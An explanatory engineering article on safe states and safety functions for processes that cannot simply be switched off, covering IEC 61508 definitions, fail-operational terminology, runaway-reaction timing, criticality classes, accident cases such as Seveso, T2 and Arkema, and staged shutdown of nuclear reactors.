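# Safety functions for processes that cannot safely be switched off

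## What a safe state is, and when standing still is not one

A safety function is an action that a system must carry out to reach or keep a safe state when a specified hazard arises. Engineers build such functions into presses, chemical plants, trains, cars and medical equipment, and most of them work by stopping something. On a metalworking press, for example, the hazard is a hand under the ram. When someone opens the guard, a switch cuts the power, a spring-applied brake clamps the shaft and the ram stays where it is. The press then remains safe for as long as the power is off.

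Stopping every machine can make a chemical reactor more dangerous. Suppose the reaction gives off heat, and a pump drives cooling water through a jacket around the vessel. Cutting the power to the installation stops the pump and the stirrer, and may also close the feed valve, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. Without the flow of cooling water to remove the heat, the contents get hotter and the reaction speeds up, which is how a runaway reaction begins.

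A safe state is a condition of the controlled process or machine, not of its computer, that keeps the risk from the specified hazard acceptable. The press has a passive safe state, which lasts without power, control or attention, because its designers gave it a brake that keeps the raised ram from falling. A maintained safe state lasts only while something keeps working, such as a pump, a flight computer or a person, and it is the only kind the vessel has while the reaction runs.

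Both plants can use a trip, an automatic action that moves a process towards its safe state when a measured value crosses a limit. For instance, a high temperature reading can shut the feed valve. Designers usually arrange for a loss of power to cause the trip, a design called de-energise-to-trip. In a common layout, an electric current holds a valve open against a spring, and the safety system trips the plant by switching the current off. A blown fuse, a cut cable or a failed controller then has the same effect as a deliberate trip, so many likely faults move the plant towards its safe state. The design also causes some false trips, which are tolerable only where the tripped condition is itself safe.

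The opposite arrangement, energise-to-trip, needs power to act. It suits hazards where a false trip does harm. For example, if a cut cable could trigger a fire system that floods a machinery room with carbon dioxide, a slip during maintenance could suffocate the people inside. Energise-to-trip is also hard to avoid where the safety action is sustained work, such as running a pump, which a spring cannot do for long. But a broken wire disables the function without anyone noticing, so designers have to add circuit monitoring, a second power supply and regular tests.

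Engineers separately grade how dependable a safety function has to be, using four safety integrity levels (SILs). *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) describes them as running from moderately stringent at SIL 1 to very stringent at SIL 4. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, explains that engineers choose the level by comparing the risk at hand with the risk they can accept. Engineers measure dependability as the probability of failure when needed for a function that acts only in rare emergencies, and as the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts often or runs all the time.

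In the vessel, a trip that shuts the feed valve may sit idle for years, while the cooling has to work every hour that the reaction runs. Lundteigen defines functional safety as the safety that active systems achieve in response to hazardous situations, and remarks that it concerns systems activated only in such situations. That definition does not quite fit the cooling. But she also includes control functions that operate continuously wherever safety depends on them, as in many machines and in railway signalling.

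A SIL measures how reliably a safety function carries out its action, not whether that action is the right one. A SIL 3 function that cut the power to the vessel's cooling pump would reliably put the process in the wrong state.

### The definition in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, from which committees for particular industries derive their own standards. The first edition of Part 4, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or equipment under control, is the machinery, apparatus or plant itself, as distinct from the system that controls it.

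The definition itself fits the press, and a note under it covers plants like the vessel. According to the note, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on its way from a potentially hazardous condition to the final safe state. In some situations, "a safe state exists only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", for a short time or indefinitely. The intermediate states correspond to what the following sections call staged safe states, an ordered series in which each state is safe for a limited time and leads to the next. The state that needs continuous control is a maintained safe state. A specifier who writes "keep cooling until the vessel is below a stated temperature, then drain it" is therefore working within the standard's idea of a safe state and does not need an exemption from it.

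The same part of the IEC standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk by reference to the current values of society. Ladkin objects that nobody has defined "unacceptable", and that the text leaves open who does the accepting and how anyone would find out what society's values are. He has a point, though engineers face this difficulty whenever they set a risk target. Calling a state safe is therefore a judgement about risk, and for a maintained safe state that judgement has to include the chance that the pump stops.

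In the 1998 text, harm means injury to people or damage to their health, including injury that follows from damage to property or the environment. A duplicate payment is not harm in this sense. The definition in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is about as narrow. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) notes that this definition leaves out damage to property and reputation. The IEC text lets an analyst widen the scope, for example to include environmental damage, but only when the project first defines it. Anyone who applies these definitions to software that moves money has to add financial loss at that stage.

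The IEC replaced the 1998 text with a second edition, which IEC (2010) describes as a technical revision, and a third is close. DPS's *IEC 61508-4 ED3*, a status page from the Albanian standards body, shows part 4 at the final-text stage on 1 June 2026. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry in a commercial standards tracker, still lists part 1 as in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. Publication may come in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, an undated page from a group whose members help to draft the standard. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

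The note on intermediate and continuously controlled states may be worded differently in the new edition. IEC's committee draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists significant changes that include edited definitions and reworded notes throughout, but none specific to the safe state. A contract that relies on the note should quote it from a named edition.

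### The plant and its computer

Stolte and colleagues report that Kopetz, who writes on the design of real-time computer systems, also treats a safe state as a condition of the equipment under control, not of the computer system. A controller can detect a fault, close its files, switch off its outputs and halt in a well-defined condition. If one of those outputs was driving the cooling pump, the vessel will then heat up.

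Most of the automotive definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected instead tie the safe state to a specific condition of the system or subsystem being analysed. ISO 26262 defines it as an "operating mode", and its examples of operating modes include "system off". A minority of writers effectively agree with Kopetz; one source in the survey describes a condition in which the vehicle and its occupants are safe. Stolte and colleagues want a definition that works at every level, from a single motor to a whole car, so they define it as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. They add that one can often judge this only by looking at the neighbouring systems and the larger system around it.

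Calling a motor "safe" when it is off implies that everything relying on the motor is safe without it. Kopetz's usage makes this claim explicit, because the specifier must state the condition of the car or the vessel.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded

Engineers also need terms for what a system does after a fault, and "fail-safe" is the obvious one. IEC declined to use the concept in its general standard in 1998, reasoning that it helps when a system is fairly simple and its ways of failing are well known, but that programmable electronics range far beyond such systems. The IEC draft of 2025 still does not use the concept explicitly, but accepts designs based on it if they meet the relevant clauses.

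Stolte and colleagues, at two German universities, found that many papers on automated driving used "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" without defining them, and that the papers that did define them disagreed. Some defined a fail-operational system as one that abandons normal operation after a fault and continues only until it reaches a defined state. Others defined it as one that keeps its full function. Outside the car industry, Kopetz used "fail-operational" for a system that still provides a minimal level of service, while Möller and Hansson, writing on nuclear safety, used "fail-safe" for something designed not to fail.

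These differences matter to a buyer. A supplier could deliver a steering system that works after a fault just long enough to reach the hard shoulder, when the customer expected one that would finish the journey. Both the supplier and the customer could have used the term "fail-operational" in good faith.

To settle the terminology, the group sorts systems by four criteria, in order: whether a fault is present, whether the system can still keep a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should.

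| Term | Fault present | Safe state kept | Function provided | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | yes | no | none |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | no | any | any |

In their notation, *f* is a combination of faults and *o(f)* is the system's operability. *o(f)* is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. A system is fail-safe for *f* when *o(f)* = 0. When *o(f)* = 1, it is fail-operational if the available performance is at least the nominal performance, and fail-degraded if it is lower. An engine's limp-home mode, which lets a car continue at reduced speed, is fail-degraded.

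A label such as fail-operational therefore applies to a system under a particular combination of faults. To call a whole system fail-operational without qualification, an engineer would have to know every combination, and twenty distinct faults give just over a million. The car industry usually assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, which is workable as long as the specification states the assumption.

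Their example of steer-by-wire, in which two electric motors turn the wheels with no mechanical link to the driver, shows how a component and the whole system can have different labels. When motor A develops a fault, it produces no torque, so motor A is fail-safe. In an illustrative case, the steering needs up to 100 units of torque. If motor B can supply all 100, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only 60, and 60 is enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can supply only 10 and the car cannot hold its lane, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A failed as designed.

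The reactor vessel's cooling likewise cannot be fail-safe in this sense while the reaction runs, because the vessel would not be in a safe state without it. It has to be fail-operational or fail-degraded, at least until the vessel is cool. The scheme does not specify how long a function must continue after a failure. Cooling that runs on batteries for two hours after a power cut is fail-operational only for those two hours, and an operator cannot tell from the label alone whether that time has run out. Definitions of "fail-operational" that require operation until the system reaches a defined state were perhaps meant to address this. A specification can keep the scheme's simpler terms and state the duration separately.

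### Four reasons why stopping can be dangerous

**Some processes keep releasing energy** after they are switched off. The vessel is one example. Nuclear fuel is another, because radioactive decay produces heat after the chain reaction has ended. Switching off stops the cooling while the source continues to release energy. The source often weakens as the chemicals run out or the fuel decays. A maintained safe state can then become a passive one, provided the cooling continues until that point.

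Some machines can stop safely only in certain positions or states of motion. An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-flight, a walking robot that loses power in mid-step falls over, and a crane that stops with its load above a busy street endangers the people below. Such a machine has to reach a safe position before it stops, and it needs working sensors, power and control throughout the move. The fault that prompted the stop may well have damaged one of them.

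Switching off a machine can endanger people or systems that depend on its service. A hospital ventilator that switches itself off is harmless to touch, but its patient is in danger. An analyst who draws the system boundary around the machine will miss this hazard, which is one practical reason to follow Stolte and colleagues in looking at the neighbouring systems. Unlike the heat from a reaction that is dying down, the need for the service does not usually fade while the service is off, so something else has to take over, preferably before the stop.

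Some changes begin and end in a safe state but pass through an unsafe one, so stopping partway is unsafe. An operator re-routing a pipeline may have opened the new path without yet closing the old one. An AI agent halted partway through a payment may have charged the customer without recording the order. Because nothing need be hot, moving or in use, a half-made change can look like a passive safe state until someone relies on the record or opens the next valve. Waiting does not fix the problem. Someone has to finish or reverse the change, and to do that they need to know how far it got.

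A stop can be unsafe for several of these reasons at once. When a surgical robot halts during an operation, its instrument may be inside the patient, the repair may be half done, and the patient may depend on the procedure continuing. Holding the arm rigid keeps the instrument in place for the moment, but the surgeon still has to remove it and finish the repair by hand.

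## Finding out whether stopping is dangerous

The danger of a stop depends on what the machine is doing at the time. An escalator has about the simplest kind of stop, a red button that anyone may press. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, contrasts it with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant, but points out that even this button can injure riders when someone presses it without cause. Because pressing it is harmless when the escalator is empty, an analyst who looked only at that case would miss the danger. Each phase of the work therefore has to be examined separately.

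The analyst first lists the operating phases, including those in which little seems to happen, such as cleaning, waiting for a laboratory result, the gap between shifts, and storage. The analyst then writes the ways each phase can stop next to it. Someone may order a stop, the power may fail, the cooling or the stirrer may fail on its own, or the control signal may disappear. Each way of stopping needs its own line because each leaves different equipment running. An ordered stop can shut the feed and leave the cooling on, whereas a power cut may stop both. When a control signal disappears, a valve may spring shut, spring open or stay where it was, depending on the design.

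For each line, the analyst works out the condition of the process after a minute, an hour and a day, and marks the line if the stop creates a hazard. Only automatic equipment can be relied on to act within a minute. An operator on site may be able to act within an hour, and a problem that takes a day to develop may appear after everyone has gone home. If the condition is still changing after a day, the analyst extends the line until the condition settles. If it never settles without working equipment, the safe state has to be maintained, and the specification has to include what maintains it.

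Each entry should also show whether it is based on a measurement, a calculation or a guess. If an entry about hot, reactive material is based on a guess, that is a reason to order a test.

Chemical companies already have a broader method for this, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works out the effects of possible deviations from normal operation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report on a fatal explosion in Florida, recommends that hazard analyses of batch reactors cover stirrer failure, loss of cooling, contamination and wrongly measured ingredients. Of these, stirrer failure and loss of cooling are stops. The phase-by-phase analysis also covers when a stop happens, and it includes stops that someone orders.

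The assessment should also cover restarting. At Hoechst's Griesheim plant in Frankfurt in 1993, operators turned off a reactor's stirrer to check the liquid level and did not turn it back on before continuing. Gustin (2001) explains in *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents* that they then added the second ingredient and heated the vessel, which would normally have needed cooling. When someone restarted the stirrer, more than half of the first ingredient had still not reacted. The sudden mixing set off a runaway reaction, and about ten tonnes of the mixture escaped through a safety valve.

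Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, describes a similar case at a Mitsui Chemical plant in Japan in 2012. An emergency shutdown switched a reactor to emergency cooling water and replaced its air supply with nitrogen, while the stirring continued. About 70 minutes later the temperature had not dropped, so the staff released the interlock to return to the normal cooling water. This also stopped the nitrogen supply and the stirring. The upper layer of liquid had no cooling coil, and the organic peroxide in it went on decomposing until the reactor burst, killing one person. A hazard analysis that included the loss of stirring after the shutdown was released would have drawn attention to that layer.

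### The heat balance of a runaway reaction

The temperature in a vessel with a heat-producing reaction depends on how fast the reaction produces heat and how fast the cooling jacket removes it. Heat production grows roughly exponentially as the mixture gets hotter, but heat removal grows only linearly because it is proportional to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

At the normal operating temperature, heat is produced and removed at the same rate. If the mixture warms by a degree, removal increases by more than production, and the temperature falls back. But production rises exponentially with temperature while removal rises linearly, so production eventually overtakes removal. Above the temperature where this happens, each extra degree adds more to production than to removal, and the mixture heats faster and faster.

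When the coolant stops flowing, the water in the jacket warms towards the temperature of the mixture and soon removes very little heat. The reaction may then produce heat faster than the jacket can remove it, whatever the temperature, until the ingredients run out. A stirrer failure can have much the same effect even with the coolant pump running, because the stirrer brings hot liquid to the cold wall.

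Whether stopping is dangerous also depends on the size of the vessel. A vessel ten times as wide as another of the same shape holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the wall area, so it has a tenth of the cooling surface per litre. A reaction that needs no cooling in a laboratory flask may therefore need a great deal in a plant.

The adiabatic temperature rise measures how much damage the reaction could do. It is the rise that would follow if all the heat stayed in the mixture:

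ΔT = Q / c

Here Q is the heat that the reaction can still release per kilogram of mixture, and c is the specific heat capacity, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one kelvin. Lecture notes from Masaryk University (2020) give typical values of c as 4.2 kJ/(kg K) for water and about 1.8 kJ/(kg K) for organic solvents. A hypothetical reaction that can release 360 kJ/kg would heat a mixture with the heat capacity of water by about 86 K, and one with the heat capacity of an organic solvent by about 200 K.

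### How long the mixture takes to run away

The adiabatic rise shows how hot the mixture could get but not how soon. For that, engineers estimate the time to maximum rate (TMR), the time from the loss of cooling until the reaction is going at its fastest:

TMR = R T² c / (q E)

R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol K). T is the temperature in kelvin when cooling is lost, c is the specific heat capacity as before, and q is the heat output per kilogram at that temperature. E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction rate rises with temperature. Laboratories obtain q and E by measuring samples in a calorimeter.

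As an example with assumed values, a mixture at 400 K (127 °C) has a specific heat capacity c of 2,000 J/(kg K), a heat output q of 10 W/kg and an activation energy E of 100 kJ/mol. A temperature rise of R T²/E, here 13.3 K, multiplies the heat output by about 2.7. At its starting output, the mixture warms by 0.005 K per second and would take 2,660 seconds, or about 44 minutes, to warm by 13.3 K. The time to maximum rate (TMR) is also 2,660 seconds. It is the sum of the times taken for each degree of warming, which get shorter as the reaction speeds up.

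The temperature rises slowly for most of the 44 minutes. The mixture warms by 0.3 K in the first minute and by about 8 K in the first twenty. After forty minutes it is about 31 K hotter than at the start, and the rest of the rise comes in the last few minutes. An operator who waits for an alarming temperature may have almost no time left to act.

Cooling the same mass to 380 K before the failure slows the reaction and lowers the heat output to about 2.1 W/kg. The TMR is then about 3.2 hours, more than four times as long as at 400 K. At about 356 K, the TMR reaches 24 hours.

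The example below applies the analysis to a vessel of this mixture, assuming that no heat escapes once the cooling stops.

| Phase | What stops | After a minute | After an hour | After a day | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging cold solvent | Power | No change | No change | No change | No |
| Reaction at 400 K | Feed only, on an operator's order | No visible change | Reaction dying down | Cool | No |
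| Reaction at 400 K | Power, and with it feed, cooling and stirring | 0.3 K warmer | Runaway, at about 44 minutes | Vessel vented or burst | Yes |
| Reaction at 400 K | Stirrer only; feed continues | Unreacted feed starts to collect | Large unreacted charge | Vessel full or feed used up | Yes, above all on restart |
| Reaction at 400 K | Control signal; valves stay as they were | No visible change | Possibly too much feed or too little cooling | Vessel full or feed used up | Yes |
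| Same mixture at 380 K | Power | No visible change | About 4 K warmer | Runaway, at about 3.2 hours | Yes |
| Same mixture at 300 K | Power | No change | No change | No change | No |

At 300 K the calculated TMR is more than a year. A real vessel would lose heat through its walls faster than such a slow reaction produced it, so the cold mixture is in a passive safe state. At 380 K the reaction runs away later the same day, so an analyst who checked only the first hour would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

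The formula ignores heat lost through the walls and the gradual consumption of the ingredients. Both omissions make the estimate shorter than the real time, which is the safer error. The formula also assumes that the reaction rate depends only on temperature, which is more dangerous. Some decompositions are autocatalytic, meaning their own products speed them up. Such a mixture can give off almost no heat for hours and then accelerate sharply, so a TMR calculated from its early heat output would be far too long.

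*Assessment of runaway probability*, from the French engineering reference work *Techniques de l'Ingénieur*, says there is no direct way to measure the probability of a runaway. It uses the time to maximum rate (TMR) as a stand-in and considers whether there would be enough time to regain control. That is reasonable for a staffed plant with the means to cool or dilute the mixture, but a TMR of seven hours is little help in a plant that will be empty for the weekend.

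### Stoessel's criticality classes

A company with dozens of reactions needs to know which ones to study first. Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, a lecture by the engineer whose name the method carries, presents five criticality classes as a tool for both assessment and design. They rank a process by what would happen if it lost its cooling, using four temperatures:

- The process temperature is the one at which the reaction normally runs.
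- The maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) is the one that the intended reaction would reach by itself after a cooling failure.
- The maximum technical temperature (MTT) is the boiling point in an open vessel. In a closed one it is the temperature at the pressure limit.
- TD24 is the temperature at which the unwanted decomposition of the mixture has a TMR of 24 hours.

| Class | Temperatures from lowest to highest | Effect of losing cooling |
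|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The reaction finishes below boiling and decomposition stays slow |
| 2 | Process, MTSR, TD24, MTT | As in class 1, but boiling would not stop further heating before decomposition became fast |
| 3 | Process, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The mixture boils and decomposition stays slow |
| 4 | Process, MTT, TD24, MTSR | The mixture boils, and only the boiling keeps it from decomposing |
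| 5 | Process, TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | Decomposition becomes fast before the mixture can boil |

Purdue University describes the thermal risk as increasing from class 1 to class 5. Boiling matters because vapour carries heat away and can hold the temperature steady, provided it has somewhere to go. If a condenser returns the vapour as liquid, the condenser must itself be cooled. If the same pump supplies the condenser and the jacket, a pump failure would stop both at once, and a process assessed as class 4 could lose its last protection.

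A hypothetical reaction at 80 °C has an MTSR of 140 °C, a TD24 of 125 °C and a solvent that boils at 110 °C, which puts it in class 4. Replacing the solvent with one that boils at 150 °C would put it in class 5, although the reaction itself has not changed. If the company instead keeps the first solvent, it could feed one ingredient slowly enough that most of it reacts on arrival. Little unreacted material would then remain to produce heat if the feed stops when the cooling does. That might lower the MTSR to 100 °C and put the process in class 1.

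The MTSR changes as ingredients go in and react, so the class can differ from one phase to the next. The analyst needs to identify the worst moment of the batch, which is usually when the vessel holds the most unreacted material.

An engineer can use the ranking to decide what to examine, but not to size the equipment. Stoessel (2025), in *Criticality classes for physical operations*, uses the classes to guide the choice of protection strategy, and says that in classes 3, 4 and 5 the engineer must determine quantitatively how the process behaves at the MTT. He also extends the method to heated operations without a reaction. In these, the heating system is the source of energy, so the engineer examines a failure of the heating system.

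The 24 hours in TD24 are a convention about how long people need to respond. A mixture that would take 30 hours to run away passes that test, but if staff left it on Saturday morning, it would run away on Sunday afternoon. The analyst should compare the TMR with the longest time staff might leave the material unattended.

### What the analysis would have found at three plants

Three well-documented accidents followed a stop or a loss of cooling. They took about ten minutes, seven hours and three days to develop.

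On Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at the ICMESA factory in Meda, near Milan, shut down a batch of trichlorophenol, a chemical used to make a disinfectant. The plant did not operate at weekends. They had distilled off only 15 per cent of the solvent. Hailwood reports that the operating procedure allowed a shutdown only before any solvent had come off, or after the distillation was complete and cold water had quenched the reaction. The workers turned off the heating and the stirrer and left the mixture at about 158 °C with no active cooling.

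A bursting disc, a plate that breaks to relieve pressure, opened at 12:37 that afternoon. Accounts of the shutdown time differ by about an hour, so the disc opened either six and a half or seven and a half hours after the shutdown. The cloud that escaped carried dioxin over some 1,800 hectares, including the town of Seveso. *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a case study by the British safety regulator HSE, attributes no human deaths to the dioxin but reports that many people fell ill.

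The cause of the runaway was a puzzle for years, since the known decomposition began at about 220 °C. Hailwood favours Theofanous's 1981 explanation. The vessel was only about a third full, and very hot steam in the heating coils had brought the bare upper wall to about 300 °C. Without stirring, heat radiating from that wall could warm a thin surface layer of the mixture to 220–230 °C and start the decomposition there. Gustin thinks no overheating was necessary. The solvent and the caustic soda form a compound whose decomposition is autocatalytic, and he argues that this decomposition may already have been active at 160 or 170 °C. It appeared only at 230–250 °C in rapid heating tests, but in samples held at 190 °C it began after a long delay.

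The entry that mattered was "distillation part complete, ordered stop, after a day". According to Gustin, nobody had checked whether the mixture was stable at that temperature for that long. If he is right, holding a sample hot for a weekend could have revealed the danger. But if Theofanous is right, a small, evenly heated sample might have shown nothing, so the analyst would also have had to consider the hot wall. Either way, the entry would have been a guess about a hot, reactive mixture, and the written procedure already ruled out stopping at that point. The Italian prosecution claimed that the reactor had never before been left in this state, and nobody disputed it. Hailwood nevertheless considers a part-way stop a realistic possibility that the company could have foreseen.

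The workers at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, had far less time. On 19 December 2007 the company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. Under the procedure, the operator heated the mixture to about 149 °C, then turned off the heating and let the reaction warm it further. At about 182 °C he was to start the cooling, which injected city water into a jacket around the reactor and let it boil away. This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem, and at 1:33 pm the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32.

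The U.S. Chemical Safety Board tested the recipe and found a second, more violent reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, that began above about 199 °C. Cooling started 17 °C below that temperature. One of the owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, but he reported that they never went above 193 °C, about 6 °C below the start of the second reaction. The small reactor needed no cooling, but a vessel of the same shape with the plant reactor's volume of 2,450 gallons would have about a twentieth of the wall area per litre to lose heat through.

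At T2, the case to examine was a loss of cooling during the first reaction step, above 149 °C. Turning off the heating could not help, because the reaction was supplying the heat. A single blocked pipe or faulty valve could disable the cooling, and the operator had no backup water immediately available. Earlier procedures had included instructions for a cooling failure, but the version in use did not. A design consultant had advised the company to carry out a HAZOP, but the Board found no evidence that it did. The Board thinks a thorough one would probably have led the company to do the missing tests.

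The company could also have used boiling to cool the mixture. Its bursting disc opened at 400 psi, by which time the second reaction had begun and no size of disc could have saved the reactor. The Board calculated that a disc set to open at 75 psi would probably have let the mixture boil and vent during the first reaction, removing heat and ingredients before the second could start.

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, which decompose slowly at any temperature and give off heat. Above a certain temperature, which depends partly on the packaging, they produce heat faster than it can escape, and the decomposition accelerates. The company kept its most sensitive products in cold stores at between −29 and −18 °C. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) describes how the plant halted production on 25 August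 2017 as Hurricane Harvey approached. That made the reactors safer, but the roughly 167 tonnes of peroxide in the cold stores still needed refrigeration.

Floodwater cut the main power at about two in the morning on 28 August. The emergency generators started, but the rising water forced workers to switch them off. The crew moved the peroxide into nine refrigerated lorry trailers but could not get three of them to higher ground because of the flood. The first trailer burned on 31 August, and the other two caught fire the next day. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes.

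An analyst who listed only the production phases would have missed the decisive line, "Storage, power lost, after three days". Gustin's account of Bhopal supports counting storage as a phase, since the plant had been shut down for six weeks when water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate in December 1984 and caused the disaster. Arkema knew its products needed refrigeration and had provided spare refrigeration units, generators, liquid nitrogen and the trailers. But its hazard analysis recorded no flood risk, and one flood disabled them all. The analyst therefore has to ask whether the event that causes the stop would also disable the backup.

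Even asking that question might not have been enough at Crosby. The Board judged that the safeguards could probably have coped with a once-in-a-hundred-years flood, but that industry guidance at the time would not have led the company to prepare for one as deep as Harvey's. By 3 September, six trailers on higher ground had still not caught fire. Nobody could safely check or unload them, so the emergency services burned them deliberately to let residents go home.

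## Choosing a sequence of safe states and the time each allows

At Crosby, burning the last six trailers was the only safe option left, but a week earlier the site still had power and working cold stores. Safe options disappear as a site loses power, water and access. A specifier therefore has to choose the safe states in advance, put them in order and work out how long each one lasts.

### Options when the process cannot rest

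An operator who cannot leave a process at rest has five broad options, which the table applies to the reactor vessel from the earlier sections.

| Option | In the vessel | What it uses up | Can anyone undo it? | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep cooling the mixture | Power, coolant, attention | Yes | Pump, stirrer, coolant supply |
| Finish | Let the ingredients react fully, then cool | Time, and more cooling | No | Pump, stirrer, usually the controller |
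| Reverse | Return the valves to their earlier positions | Time | Usually | Valves, and a record of what changed |
| Remove the hazard | Dump the batch into cold water | The batch and the space in the dump tank | No | One valve and a clear pipe |
| Hand over | Switch to a standby pump or another crew | The standby's fuel or energy | Usually | The standby and the switch |

Holding keeps the other options open, so it suits a fault that a crew can probably repair in time. But it continuously uses up resources, and a crew that expects the power back at any moment may hold until too little remains for the next step.

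Finishing makes sense when little work is left and that work does not need the failed part. The written procedure at Seveso effectively required finishing once distillation had begun. Many tasks have a point of no return, after which finishing is safer or easier than reversing. Reversing suits a change of valve positions better than a chemical reaction, because an operator usually cannot turn the product back into its ingredients.

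Removing the hazard often needs the least equipment. A spring can open the dump valve, gravity can empty the vessel, and the cold water in the dump tank cools and dilutes the mixture. Staff may put off the decision because the company loses the batch, which is an argument for an automatic trip at a stated temperature. The dump tank needs enough free space for the mixture, and the mixture must not react with the water.

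Handing over works only if the standby is running, or certain to start, before the original equipment stops.

The specifier should usually check first whether an option depends on the part that failed, because this can rule it out immediately. After a power cut, neither the main pump nor an electric standby on the same switchboard can hold the temperature, but a spring-opened dump valve still works.

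### Putting the states in order

One option is seldom enough. The vessel might hold on battery power for an hour and then, if the mains have not returned, dump its contents. These are staged safe states, and the specification needs four entries for each stage:

- **Entry condition:** what has to be true before the stage can begin, such as a pressure low enough for a particular pump.
- **Coping time:** how long a maintained safe state can last on the resources at hand.
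- **Dependencies:** every supply, machine, instrument and person that the stage needs.
- **Exit:** the condition or time at which the process moves on, where it goes, and what to do if that next state is unavailable.

The resource that runs out first sets the coping time. Suppose, with assumed figures, that batteries can run the vessel's cooling pump for 120 minutes but the coolant tank lasts only 90. The coping time is then 90 minutes. The crew cannot wait that long before acting, because the next stage takes time to set up:

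latest start = coping time − time to set up the next stage − margin

If draining the vessel takes 15 minutes and the specifier adds a 15-minute margin, the dump has to start by minute 60. The specifier can let the crew keep the mixture at that point if it is already cold enough to stay stable until the morning shift. Otherwise the valve opens.

The first edition of IEC 61511 Part 1, the functional safety standard for the process industry, requires a safety system that has put the process in a safe state to keep it there until someone starts a reset, unless the specification directs otherwise (IEC, 2003). This suits a passive safe state, but for a staged sequence the specifier has to write each later transition into the specification. Otherwise, the system may stay in the first stage until its batteries run out.

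The other clause limits how long the plant can hold. If a safety system with a spare channel develops a dangerous fault, the plant may keep operating while a crew repairs it, provided the repair finishes within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. If it does not, a specified action has to achieve or maintain a safe state. If the system has no spare channel, the plant needs additional measures during the repair that reduce the risk at least as much as the working system did. IEC issued a second edition of the standard in 2016.

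Perez notes that American law also provides for work to stop "in a safe and orderly manner", even when a federal court halts it because of an imminent danger.

### A nuclear reactor after a trip

A power reactor shuts down in three stages. A trip pushes control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The reactor is then in hot shutdown, with its water still well above 100 °C and under pressure. In cold shutdown the water is below 100 °C, and the operators can use ordinary low-pressure pumps. Exact definitions vary between reactor types.

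| Stage | Entry condition | Coping time | Depends on | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | A reading crosses its limit | Short, until cooling has to take over | Control rods, cooling that starts at once | Chain reaction stopped, cooling confirmed |
| Hot shutdown | Chain reaction stopped | Hours to days without mains or generators | High-pressure cooling, water, valves, instruments | Pressure low enough for low-pressure pumps |
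| Cold shutdown | Water below 100 °C | As long as the pumps run, plus the time the water takes to heat up | Low-pressure pumps, power, somewhere to send the heat | Fuel removed, or cool enough to need no pumps |

The sequence is necessary because splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments, whose decay no control rod can stop. Engineers often estimate the resulting decay heat with a formula that bears the names of the physicists Way and Wigner:

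P / P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, and P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown. T is how long the reactor had been running, and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. The short-lived fragments decay first, so the heat falls steeply in the first hour and then more and more slowly.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW that has run for a year. The last two columns show how much water the heat would boil away, assuming the water is already at 100 °C and atmospheric pressure, where boiling a kilogram takes about 2.26 MJ.

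| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled per hour | Total water boiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6% | 181 MW | – | – |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes | 63 tonnes |
| 8 hours | 0.60% | 18 MW | 29 tonnes | 310 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes | 690 tonnes |
| 3 days | 0.32% | 9.5 MW | 15 tonnes | 1,540 tonnes |
| 7 days | 0.24% | 7 MW | 11 tonnes | 2,780 tonnes |

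The coping time of a given stock of water therefore depends on when the crew starts to use it. The 310 tonnes that last eight hours immediately after the trip would last nearly 16 hours if the crew started using them a day later. Cooling uses more water per hour early in the sequence, but each hour of it makes the next stage easier.

The formula is only a rough guide. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, such expressions overestimate the heat by up to a factor of two, especially for fuel that has cooled for more than a few days. But Hokkaido University (2025) found good agreement between a similar formula and a detailed calculation that tracked 1,300 fission products. Argonne also questions the formula's name, since neither of the papers usually cited for the formula appears to contain it.

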